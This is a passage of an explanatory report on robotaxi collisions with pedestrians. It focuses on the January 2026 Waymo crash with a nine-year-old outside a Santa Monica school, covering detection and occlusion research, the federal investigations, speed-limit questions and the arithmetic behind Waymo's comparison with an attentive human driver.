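# Robotaxi collisions with pedestrians and with children near schools

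## How a robotaxi detects people and decides when to yield

A robotaxi is a taxi with nobody at the wheel. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car, operates it within set areas and conditions. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo said in its February 2026 statement *Advice, not control* that it had 3,000 vehicles and that they drove over four million miles a week. Some of its cars have hit pedestrians, including a nine-year-old near a Santa Monica elementary school in January 2026, and others have driven past school buses that were loading children.

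Two federal agencies investigate such events. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible vehicle defects and can order recalls. In November 2026, it opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall had fixed their behaviour around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, but cannot require them.

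### From sensor returns to braking

Suppose a girl steps into the road some way ahead of a robotaxi. The ADS has to detect and classify her (perception), estimate where she will be over the next few seconds (prediction), and choose the car's path and speed (planning).

A robotaxi detects people with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras pick up shape and colour, and are the only sensors that can read a sign or a traffic light. Lidar sweeps the street with laser beams and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points, each with a distance attached. Radar measures distance and speed, and keeps working in rain, snow and darkness. Waymo (2026) highlights the short-range lidars in its sixth-generation system, which add accurate distances to the camera images. This matters when the car is passing within a few feet of somebody. The Santa Monica car ran the fifth generation, whose software also merges data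 from the different sensors into one picture and uses machine-learned models for perception, prediction and planning (Waymo, 2021).

The software must detect the girl by separating her from the road surface and the parked car beside her in the merged data. It then classifies her as a pedestrian and tracks her by linking current sensor readings to those from a fraction of a second earlier, which gives her direction and speed. It uses the track, the label and the surroundings to predict her likely paths, such as continuing across, stopping halfway or turning back. The planner compares the car's possible movements with those paths and selects a movement. If it selects a stop, the car still needs braking distance, which increases steeply with speed.

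In the newest systems, these stages overlap. Engineers used to choose by hand which facts perception passed to prediction. For a vehicle, these might include its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo now lets its model learn how best to represent each object, because a fixed list can leave out something crucial. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses the sensor data and a second, the decoder, that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. A separate onboard layer then checks the trajectory. Learned representations are hard for a person to read, which could make it harder to tell after a crash which stage went wrong, but Waymo's model also produces an explicit list of objects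 and their attributes, so there should be something to inspect.

### What an error looks like at each stage

If the ADS never detects the girl, the car drives on as if she were not there. There is no public data on how often this happens in working robotaxis. Researchers have measured how often academic camera-based detectors miss people, and these detectors miss children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) covers eight detectors on four datasets. The miss rate was significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations, and the average difference was 20.14%. The training data may be part of the cause. According to *LTV-YOLO* (2026), the usual datasets have no age labels and often contain few young pedestrians.

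Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on about 195,000 images of pedestrians from 31 European cities. Hiding the hips, knees or ankles hurt detection more than hiding the head or upper body. The detectors also did worse on people seen from the side, which is how a car usually sees somebody crossing in front of it. At the same confidence setting, one detector missed 5.6% of pedestrians and another missed 41.9%. All of this work used single camera images without lidar or radar, so none of these rates carries over to a robotaxi, though they do suggest where to look for weaknesses.

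A subtler error is to detect the girl but label her as something else, such as a stationary object or a cyclist. The software uses the label to predict how she will move. It predicts that a traffic cone will stay where it is and that a cyclist will follow the lane, and neither prediction would cause the planner to slow down for someone walking across.

Even when a robotaxi correctly identifies a pedestrian, it can mispredict their movement. People on foot change pace abruptly, and tracking their position doesn't capture cues such as gaze or intention. Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, studied 137 adults who crossed midblock (between intersections) in front of automated cars in Boston and Singapore. Their model predicted, second by second, whether a person would speed up or slow down, and was right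 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Some people seemed to speed up when the threat came from in front, perhaps to get clear of the car sooner. The sample was small and commercial systems have far more data, so the 58% figure doesn't show how accurate Waymo's predictions are. The sample also included no children.

The last kind of error is to forecast the crossing correctly and still fail to give way. An observer on the pavement can't easily tell this apart from a bad forecast. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* summarises a Washington Post column by a writer named Fowler, who in one week recorded over a dozen Waymos that did not stop while he was crossing a street. Company representatives told him the software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. The software may therefore have predicted that he would wait, or that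 the car had time to get past him. Fowler objected that a law protects him in either case and that a prediction should not override it.

Designers can make a robotaxi safer around children by having it leave them more room, even if it gets no better at spotting them. *VLM-VPI* (2026) simulated 60 child crossings and counted a conflict whenever a car and a pedestrian came within two seconds of colliding at their current speeds. There were 10 conflicts when the car used the same safety margin for everyone, and 4 when the margin was 1.4 times as large for children, although the system's miss rate stayed at 3 in 40. Raising the margin to 1.6 times removed only one more conflict. These counts are small and come from a simulation.

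### Occlusion

Everything so far assumes that the sensors have a clear view of the girl. Occlusion occurs when another object, such as a stopped SUV, blocks the sensors' view of a person. Adding cameras or lidars does little to help, since they sit on the same car and also need a line of sight.

Sometimes the car detects a person and then loses sight of her. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 30% of the road users in nuScenes, a standard research dataset, are completely out of the sensors' view at any given moment. Many research systems stop tracking such a person, and the planner then drives as if she had left the street. One reason is that the standard tests count a prediction about somebody out of view as a false alarm, so systems learn not to make such predictions. The team trained a model to keep tracking road users who are out of view, and its detection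 score for them rose from 0 to a still poor 0.249, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Deciding when to yield is harder when the car has never seen the person, because the planner has to allow for somebody who may not exist. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) calculates every position that a hidden road user could reach in the next few seconds. It makes one plan for the likely case, in which nobody appears, and another for the worst case. It follows the first plan only while it can still switch to the second. As the car moves forward and sees behind the obstacle, the set of possible positions shrinks and the car can speed up again.

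A car that expected a child behind every parked vehicle would drive very slowly through most cities, so much of the research in this field tries to make cars less cautious without giving up the guarantee. The guarantee covers only hidden road users who obey the traffic rules, so it may well not cover a child who runs out between two stopped cars. Nyberg and colleagues cite three Waymo collisions from October 2023 to April 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV blocked the view of a car, a cyclist and a turning vehicle. None involved a pedestrian, but a vehicle can hide a pedestrian in the same way.

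### Why children near schools are hard for any driver

An ordinary car can hide a small child, who may be running when she comes out from behind it. Swedler, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, analysed police-reported injuries in the United States from 2016 to 2020. Among pedestrians under ten, 43% of injuries came from "dart-outs", in which the person suddenly enters the road. The share was 19% at ages 10 to 19 and no more than 8% among adults in their twenties and thirties. About 62% of the injuries to children under ten happened away from intersections, where there is usually no signal or stop sign to slow traffic.

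Children also judge traffic differently from adults. *An Evaluation of Parent and Child Perceptions About Pediatric Pedestrian Safety Skills* reviews research in which seven- to nine-year-olds crossed quickly and looked mainly at approaching cars, while adults also noticed other hazards. A child may therefore check for a moving car, see none because a queue of vehicles blocks her view too, and cross.

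Child pedestrian deaths are fairly rare. NHTSA's *Children* (2026) reports that 172 pedestrians aged 14 and under were killed in 2024, out of 7,080 pedestrian deaths at all ages, and that an estimated 6,615 children were injured. Of the children's deaths, 69% occurred away from intersections, 51% in daylight, and 28% between 3 and 6 p.m., the three-hour period with the most deaths.

It is harder to say how many of these casualties happen near schools, because national figures do not count those separately. An earlier Toronto study, cited in *Do school crossing guards make crossing roads safer?*, found that almost half of collisions between vehicles and child pedestrians occurred at school travel times and over a third within 300 metres of a school. That may only reflect when and where children walk. In one systematic review, *Objective and Perceived Traffic Safety for Children*, some studies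 link the areas around schools to more crashes or injuries, but one found no such link within 150 metres. South Korea does count injuries inside school zones, the stretches of road near a school with special signs and often a lower speed limit. *Assessing the impact and implications of the revised Act* reports an adjusted monthly average of 35 injuries among pedestrians aged 12 and under before the country toughened its penalties and 29 afterwards. That difference could be due to chance, though severe injuries did fall.

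NHTSA's *School-Transportation-Related Traffic Crashes* (2025) lists 79 pedestrians aged 18 and under who died between 2014 and 2023 in crashes involving school transport. The deaths peaked in the hours after 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. School vehicles struck 43 of them, and other vehicles struck the other 36.

### Advising a car and driving it

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle without steering it. When Waymo's automated driving system (ADS) is uncertain about a scene, it sends a request to a remote agent, and it can use or reject the agent's answer. Waymo says the agents do not watch the cars continuously and that about 70 are on duty at any time for the whole fleet.

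In remote driving, by contrast, a person controls the steering, brakes and accelerator over a network. Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey's office, for the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that Tesla staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo says its assistance staff never drive, although its Event Response Team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

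In practice, advice from remote staff can determine what the car does. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned said their systems would ignore dangerous guidance. But the NTSB found that a Waymo had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. None of the seven would disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the driving depends on remote staff.

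Remote assistance is also too slow to help with a child who runs into the road. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 25 mph, a car travels about nine feet in 250 milliseconds, before the remote agent can begin to respond. Human advice matters in slower, more ambiguous scenes, such as a bus at the side of the road with its lights flashing, and after a crash. Several companies design their cars to reach a minimal risk condition if the connection fails, which means a stable stopped state, often at the roadside.

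### Four possible causes

When a robotaxi hits someone or passes a stopped school bus, the ADS may have missed the person or the bus's signals, or mistaken them for something else. The fault may instead be in its rules for yielding and stopping, which include how it predicts what a pedestrian will do, how much margin it leaves, and how fast it drives where it cannot see. Parked or queueing vehicles may have left too little time for any driver to react, or a human assisting the car may have given it bad information.

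One crash can have several of these causes. In Santa Monica, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed midblock between that car and a large SUV. Waymo stated in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge. If that is right, recognition worked as well as the view allowed. The car may still have been going too fast past a queue of vehicles outside a school, in which case the rules were a cause as well as the street.

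## The child struck outside a Santa Monica school in January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street in Santa Monica, California, at the stop sign in front of Grant Elementary School. The empty car then turned left onto 24th Street and headed north. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The NTSB reconstructed the collision in its preliminary report of 3 March, using video from a school surveillance camera and from the car.

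Five vehicles were queueing for the stop sign at Pearl Street in the southbound lane of 24th Street, to the left of the northbound Waymo. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She moved towards the front of the vehicle, turned into the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, and crossed quickly. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight.

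She had come from the car's left and its right-hand corner struck her, so she had already crossed most of the car's width. She might have got clear if she had had another fraction of a second.

### After the impact

The girl fell, then walked to the east kerb, where she had been heading. The Waymo kept braking and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to pull over to the kerb north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police came. In its public statement that week, Waymo mentioned the 911 call and the move to the roadside, but not the agent's part in the move.

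Moving a car that has just hit somebody is risky because the person may be under or beside it, but the girl seems to have been well out of the way. The NTSB has given no times, so outsiders cannot tell how soon the agent called 911 or whether the agent checked where she was before directing the car to move. NHTSA has said it will investigate the response after the impact as well as the driving before it. The NTSB's account mentions no remote worker until after the collision, so bad advice from a human probably did not cause the crash.

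Early reports differed on her injuries. Santa Monica police called the incident a "non-injury collision" in a statement carried by the radio station WHMI, which also said fire department staff had examined the girl and her parent was present. Waymo told NHTSA that she had minor injuries. The NTSB also says she reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Police first put the crash at around 7:40, according to *Feds Probe Waymo Collision with Child* (Casuso, 2026), but later said officers responded at about 8:31. The later time fits the 8:28 in Waymo's crash report, and the earlier one looks like a mistake.

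### A double-parked SUV or a queue

NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash. Its *ODI Resume* (2026), the opening notice from the Office of Defects Investigation, describes a child running towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. It places the crash within two blocks of the school during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB describes a line of traffic waiting at a stop sign and does not mention double parking.

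Waymo's own crash report, filed as required by NHTSA's Standing General Order and reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), is closer to the NTSB's version. It describes vehicles stopped in the opposing lane and the girl emerging from behind an SUV in that lane. The NTSB's account probably deserves the most weight, since it came five weeks after NHTSA's and rests on two sets of video, though the NTSB warns that it may still change. The accounts may also differ less than they seem to, because a parent who lets a child out while waiting in a queue is doing much the same thing as one who double-parks to do it.

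The difference between a double-parked vehicle and a queue could affect how an ADS responds. A double-parked vehicle has stopped for a reason other than traffic, so an experienced driver anticipates that a door might open or somebody might step out. People in a queue at a stop sign normally stay in their cars. Software that slows for double-parked vehicles might therefore pass a queue at its usual speed, even during school drop-off, when parents let their children out while in the queue. Waymo has not said publicly whether its software treats the two differently.

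Police said the girl had entered the road outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That would matter in a dispute about legal fault. It does less to excuse the car's design, because young children often cross away from corners, where Swedler and colleagues found that most of their pedestrian injuries happen.

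### Was the car speeding?

The NTSB places the impact in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of an adjacent school zone with a 15 mph limit. The Waymo hit the girl at 17 mph, which was under the limit at that spot but would have been 2 mph over the limit in the adjacent zone.

College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* made the bluntest accusation, that the Waymo had been speeding. Its writer visited the school on a Saturday and took the 15 mph limit to apply at the point of impact, which the writer first assumed was on Pearl Street. When readers suggested 24th Street, the writer added a note saying that the analysis still held. The NTSB's later report undercuts that analysis, because the limit at the spot it identified was 25 mph.

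In *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Newton makes a narrower version of the claim that is harder to dismiss. He acknowledges that the limit changed but argues that the car was "likely going over the speed limit moments before", reasoning that school zones have an automatic limit of 15 mph and that Waymo had conceded a speed of about 17 mph. His first premise is too broad, since the NTSB describes two neighbouring school zones with different limits, but he is right that the car had only just left the slower one. The slower zone's limit applies when children are present, according to College Towns, and NHTSA says other children were around.

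At 17 mph a car covers about 25 feet per second, and firm braking slows it to 6 mph in roughly 10 to 17 feet. If the impact was 40 feet past the boundary of the 15 mph zone, the car began braking 23 to 30 feet past the boundary, about a second after leaving the zone.

The car could have obeyed the lower limit and still reached 17 mph by then if it gained 2 mph in about a second. That is gentle acceleration, at which a car would need half a minute to reach 60 mph from a stop. Judging by the length of a five-vehicle queue, the Waymo had turned off Pearl Street only about 100 feet back, so it may well have been accelerating. But it could equally have reached 17 mph sooner and held it, in which case it slightly exceeded the limit. Both versions fit the published facts, and neither can be called likely.

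The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone, which would show whether it was speeding. Newton also says the agency found no evidence of speeding and concluded that the car did not behave recklessly. Neither statement appears in the NTSB's preliminary report, according to which all aspects of the crash remain under investigation.

The difference of 2 mph matters because the distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. On Waymo's figures, braking slowed the car from 17 mph to just under 6 mph before contact, which reduced the square of its speed by at least 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph the squared speed is only 15² = 225, so if the Waymo had been travelling at 15 mph when it began to brake, from the same point and equally hard, it would have stopped just short of the child. This simple calculation assumes constant braking and takes both of Waymo's speeds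 at face value, but any starting speed below about 15.9 mph gives the same result.

The Waymo could have been obeying the law and still driving too fast for the street. The legal dispute is about where a boundary lies, but a child can step out from between two cars on either side of it.

### Recognition and anticipation

Waymo says its software detected the girl immediately and the car braked hard. If the software had failed to recognise her as a person, the car would probably have braked late, weakly or not at all. The NTSB confirmed from video that the car braked before it hit her, but its report does not give an impact speed or a detection time, and no other outside body has confirmed when the software detected her.

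The timing roughly supports Waymo on this point. Firm braking from 17 mph to 6 mph takes between 0.6 seconds and one second. The girl had perhaps ten feet to cover between the side of the Suburban and the Waymo's right headlight, which would take one second for a child running at ten feet per second. The car must then have been braking for most of the time she was in view, leaving the software little time to identify her before braking began. This depends on Waymo's figure for the impact speed. If the car was going faster when it hit her, it braked for less time and may have recognised her more slowly. The investigators' video should show whether Waymo's figure is right.

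The ADS may have recognised a pedestrian but not registered that she was a child. This would hardly have mattered in the last second, because the car was already braking hard. A failure to recognise children might have mattered earlier, if the software passed others on the pavement without treating them as a reason to slow down.

The stronger criticism concerns the seconds before she appeared. The Waymo had just stopped in front of an elementary school, so its location was clear, and it was drop-off time. According to NHTSA, children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a line of stationary vehicles stood along the car's left side. One of them, the Suburban, was tall enough to hide a nine-year-old completely. A planner like the one Nyberg and colleagues designed allows for people hidden from its sensors. At 17 mph, this close to the queue, the Waymo could not stop in time for a running child.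 Its software may have assigned such a child too low a probability to justify slowing down, or it may not have accounted for the possibility at all.

The car's speed of 17 mph is consistent with either reading. If the car was holding a steady 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, its planner had already chosen a speed 8 mph below the limit, perhaps because of the school or the queue, but that caution was insufficient. If the car was still accelerating towards 25 mph when the girl came out, it was probably treating the queue as ordinary traffic. A record of the car's speed over the previous five seconds would largely distinguish these cases and would also show whether the car had been speeding.

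Experts who commented in the days after the crash disagreed about how much credit the car should get. Billy Riggs, who directs a programme on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in a school zone, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. That is fair, but it compares the robotaxi with a driver who is breaking the law. Waymo compares it with an attentive driver who, according to the company's model, would have hit the girl at about 14 mph "in this same situation", which presumably means approaching at the same speed.

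Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated-vehicle safety, rejected that starting point. He argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off early enough not to need a panic stop, or would have taken a different route. He drew a comparison with young drivers, who have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

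The point about the route is weaker in this case, because the car was delivering somebody to the front of the school. But it left with no passengers to delay, and driving past the five vehicles at 10 mph would have added only a few seconds to its trip. Waymo's crash report lists the car as within its operational design domain, the set of places and conditions in which the company lets it drive, so Waymo had not ruled out driving beside this school at drop-off time.

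College Towns found stop signs at each corner of the school and another at the main entrance, roughly 50 yards apart, and estimated that 20 mph was about the most any reasonable driver could reach between them. It argued that cars should creep at drop-off. This was one person's impression on a quiet Saturday, but it suggests that 17 mph was fast for the street, regardless of the posted limit. The school is over a hundred years old and has no separate lane for parents' cars, so they stop in the street. Without that queue blocking its view, the Waymo could have seen the girl before she started to cross. Instead it had about a second's warning, and its speed determined how much it could do in that time.

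### NHTSA's question

NHTSA's investigation, PE26001, is a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. It covers all vehicles running Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, an estimated 3,067, because a flaw in the software would affect them all. According to KQED, federal records showed one earlier case of a Waymo making contact with a child.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was close to a school at drop-off time, with children and possibly other vulnerable road users nearby. A car could fail this test even while driving legally. These circumstances were all knowable before the girl came into view, so the agency is asking mainly about the rules that set the car's speed and margins, and much less about how quickly it reacted. It also expects to examine how the automated driving system is meant to behave in school zones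 "and neighboring areas", including whether it keeps to posted speed limits. That wording could matter because the crash took place 40 feet beyond a change in the limit.

The notice does not define appropriate caution or specify how slowly a car should pass a queue outside a school. NHTSA will have to judge the car's caution by what the software was designed to do and what it did. The agency has asked Waymo how it maps school zones and chooses the speed limit in them, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. It also asked for the 30 seconds of video before contact, with synchronised renderings of the car's planned path, its predictions for other road users, and everyone's speed. That material could show whether the planner had allowed for somebody stepping out of the queue, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

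Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the child was doing before she emerged. The footage might show, for instance, whether she was visible through the windows of the queueing vehicles, or whether other children could be seen getting out ahead of her. Either would make Waymo's statement that it detected her as soon as she began to emerge less reassuring.

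The NTSB still listed its findings as preliminary in September 2026, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since then on the probable cause or on whether the robotaxi was cautious enough.

### Reactions in Santa Monica and beyond

The Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District confirmed that the student was safe and said it was in contact with the school and the family, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. Santa Monica police kept the incident under review and, like Waymo, became a party to the NTSB investigation. The city had announced no policy change when Santa Monica Next reported on the local response in February, in *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*.

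A local road-safety group, Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets, sided with Waymo. Leonora Camner, a parent who spoke for the group, said that distracted and speeding human drivers were the most persistent threat to children. She said some parents saw a benefit in cars that obey stop signs, hold a consistent speed and react faster than people do. She wanted more Waymos, along with lower speed limits and streets designed to slow traffic. The crash offers some support for lower speed limits. If the 15 mph zone had extended a little further up 24th Street, it would have covered the place where the girl crossed, and a car that kept to the limit would probably have stopped in time.

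Peter Finn and Victor Mineros, who chair Teamsters California, called the federal investigation a "horrifying wake-up call" and asked the California Public Utilities Commission to suspend Waymo's operating permit indefinitely. They also accused the company of continuing to pass stopped school buses illegally after earlier recalls. The union was open about its own interest, naming the threat to workers' jobs in the same sentence as the threat to children. One low-speed collision is weak evidence for or against such a suspension.

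The California Department of Motor Vehicles and the Highway Patrol met with Waymo and reviewed the incident, a department spokesperson told KQED. The department said it was working with both federal agencies.

The council of neighbouring Los Angeles, where Waymo also operates, took up the crash too. On 25 February its transportation committee considered a motion about the federal investigations. The committee's report (Los Angeles City Council, 2026) covers claims involving autonomous vehicles and their potential cost to the city. The motion describes the child as a boy walking to school, but a week later the NTSB's report described a girl who had just got out of a car. The difference matters for street design because a safer walking route would not have helped a child whose parent was queueing in the road.

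## Whether a careful human driver would have hit the child

After the crash, Waymo said its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, whereas its own car hit her at under 6 mph. Waymo did not name the model there, but the description fits NIEON (a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict). NIEON puts an imaginary human in the robotaxi's place, already travelling at 17 mph, so the result compares reflexes, and that comparison is probably about right. But the same figures imply that an attentive human who had been passing the queue at 12 or 13 mph would have stopped without hitting her.

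### How the model sets a response time

Engineers used to assume fixed reaction times for drivers. Green's influential 2000 scheme allowed about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected one and 1.5 seconds when something suddenly intrudes. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, found two problems with fixed times. People react faster when a danger develops faster, and in real traffic it is often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. A car approaching from a side road may be visible for several seconds before it is obvious that the car won't give way.

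Waymo's NIEON model measures a driver's response time from the first surprise. A driver expects, for example, that the car ahead will keep going. Evidence against that expectation accumulates until it crosses a threshold, and the driver brakes or swerves. A lower threshold makes the driver react sooner, which reduces the risk of reacting too late but causes some unnecessary braking.

To apply this to a particular conflict, an analyst writes down what the driver would have expected and what actually happened. Outside the Santa Monica school, the expectation would presumably be that the queue was only a queue. The analyst then marks the moment of the first surprising evidence and the moment when the evidence leaves no real doubt. The gap between the two is the ramp-up time, and the formula is:

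response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The response time runs from the first surprise until the car starts to slow, so it includes moving the foot to the brake. The driver takes 0.63 seconds if the surprise is complete at once and 1.1 seconds if it builds over a full second.

The two numbers in the formula come from a study in which more than 3,000 Americans drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors. Engström and colleagues examined 60 rear-end crashes and near-crashes and kept 36, mainly dropping those in which the driver looked away or never reacted. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time explains only about 30% of the variation in response time. The scatter was smaller when the danger developed quickly, as it did in Santa Monica.

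They then tested the formula on four driving-simulator studies that they had not used to fit it. It explained 62% of the variation in average response times. Its prediction was close for the fastest-developing scenario, at 0.94 seconds when people took 1.04, but much too short for the slowest, at 2.36 seconds when they took 3.16. Four averages are not many to test a model on, and all of the conflicts involved a driver following another vehicle. Waymo has fitted formulas to other kinds of conflict, but it has not said what response time it used for the girl.

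### From a response time to an impact speed

The rest of NIEON simulates what the driver does after reacting. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues start the simulated human at the robotaxi's position and speed. The car continues unchanged until the response time ends. It then brakes, with deceleration rising to 8.3 metres per second squared (m/s²) over about 0.28 seconds. Those values come from human crashes and near-crashes. The simulation also tests braking while swerving to either side, and discards any swerve that would leave the road or hit a fixed object.

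Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, tested the company's software and NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, on reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. They put the software in the place of a driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. In 16 cases it faced a conflict that needed an emergency manoeuvre. It avoided 12 of the 16 collisions, and NIEON avoided 10. The difference came entirely from vehicles turning left across the car's path. Both avoided every collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, so the study doesn't show that the software reacts better than an attentive human when somebody walks into the road.

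The same study also shows how much NIEON leaves out. Of 36 crashes that the responding driver could potentially have avoided, the software avoided 20 without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by keeping to the speed limit or slowing early, and 12 by braking hard or swerving. Because NIEON starts from the robotaxi's speed, it benefits from this early caution, but it also inherits any lack of it. In one reconstruction, the real driver had been going slightly slower than the Waymo software would have, and the simulated attentive human came out with a higher risk of serious injury than the real one.

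Scanlon and colleagues write that NIEON does not account for "managing occlusions" and that their results should not be used to judge whether the software avoids conflicts in the first place. Waymo did not include such a warning in its statement about Santa Monica.

Calling the model peer-reviewed doesn't settle much either, because neither paper contains the Santa Monica calculation. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) described both papers as peer-reviewed, and the engineering society SAE International listed the one by Scanlon and colleagues for publication in April 2026, after the crash. The model also has adjustable settings. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo uses NIEON as a pass mark for its software and chooses the response time to set how strict the test is.

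### What the three published speeds imply

For this crash, Waymo has published the robotaxi's speed before braking (about 17 mph), its speed at impact (under 6 mph) and the simulated human's speed at impact (about 14 mph). It has not published how far away the girl was when she came into view, how fast she was moving or when either driver began to brake. Some of this can be estimated, though. The sums below are not Waymo's. They apply the ordinary formula for stopping distance to its three speeds:

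d = v·t + v²/2a

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration. If a is 8 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road and close to NIEON's own value, a car travels 3.2 metres while slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph, and 1.2 metres while slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph. Both cars start at the same distance from the girl, so the simulated human must have travelled 2 metres further before braking. At 17 mph that takes 0.26 seconds, which is the software's whole advantage.

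That is believable. If the human's response time was 0.63 seconds, the shortest the rear-end formula allows, the robotaxi began to slow 0.37 seconds after the girl appeared. She would have come into view about 6 metres ahead and been hit about a second later, which is about the time a running child would have needed to cross the car's path.

The 14 mph figure is uncertain because, at such short range, it depends heavily on the response time. A human who reacted a tenth of a second sooner would have hit her at just under 12 mph, and one who reacted a tenth of a second later would have hit her at 16 mph. With the 1.5-second response time in Green's scheme, the human would have hit her before braking. So Waymo does not seem to have made its case by assuming a driver who was slow to react.

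The car's speed before the girl appeared matters at least as much. The Waymo would have stopped before reaching her if it had been going only about 1 mph slower. A human driver would have needed to be going slower still to make up for the extra quarter of a second. The table gives the highest speed from which each could have stopped in time. Each row after the first changes one of the first row's assumptions.

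| Assumption | Human's extra delay | Software could stop from | Attentive human could stop from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's speeds, braking at 8 m/s², software brakes instantly | 0.26 s | 15.9 mph | 11.9 mph |
| Software takes 0.37 s to start braking | 0.26 s | 16.2 mph | 13.3 mph |
| Braking at 6 m/s² | 0.35 s | 15.9 mph | 11.9 mph |
| Robotaxi was travelling at 16 mph | 0.28 s | 14.8 mph | 10.7 mph |
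| Robotaxi was travelling at 18 mph | 0.25 s | 17.0 mph | 13.1 mph |
| Robotaxi hit her at 8 mph | 0.22 s | 15.0 mph | 11.6 mph |

All six rows assume constant braking and the same car position when the girl came into view, and they require the car to stop completely. But she was still running, so a slightly faster car might have missed her because she had got clear. The second row is probably the most realistic, since no system brakes instantly. Across the six rows, an attentive human could have stopped from somewhere between 11 and 13 mph.

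The same calculation also favours Waymo. An attentive human driving at the posted limit of 25 mph would have hit the child at or just below that speed. Starting from the same speed, Waymo's software would have hit her at about 22 mph if it took 0.37 seconds to start braking. When the child is only 6 metres away, quick reactions help far less than a lower speed.

### Koopman on "unavoidable" crashes

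A week after the crash, Philip Koopman argued against judging robotaxis by how quickly they react. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), he compared the crash with one that happened six days before it. In that earlier crash, a robotaxi run by Amazon-owned Zoox hit the door of a parked car as the driver opened it, perhaps slightly injuring the driver's hand. Zoox said that the door opened suddenly, that its vehicle tried to avoid it and that "contact was unavoidable".

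Koopman replies that this depends on when you start counting the time the driver had to react. If somebody has just parked in a busy shopping district, a careful driver expects the door to open, and slows down or moves over within the lane. Once the door is moving it may be too late, but the driver could have acted several seconds earlier. He doesn't claim that the Zoox vehicle missed such a chance, and says nobody outside the company can tell without the video.

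Koopman makes the same argument about Santa Monica with more confidence, because NHTSA had already described the scene. It is ordinary for a child to come out from between vehicles at drop-off time, and he points out that a pedestrian coming from behind an SUV will almost inevitably appear suddenly. NIEON measures what happens after the child becomes visible. Koopman accepts that such models are useful, but says they can't show whether the driver was negligent in failing to react to an obviously risky setting. He based his remarks to Axios about slowing down or choosing another route on this argument.

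I take the core of this argument to be correct, and it needs no distrust of Waymo's numbers.

 

Scanlon and colleagues set the same limit on their model, and the table suggests that a modest amount of early caution would have been enough. Koopman's description of the robotaxi is less well supported, because he contrasts a careful human with a robot that drives obliviously at the posted speed limit, and this car was travelling 8 mph below it.

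### The careful and competent driver in law

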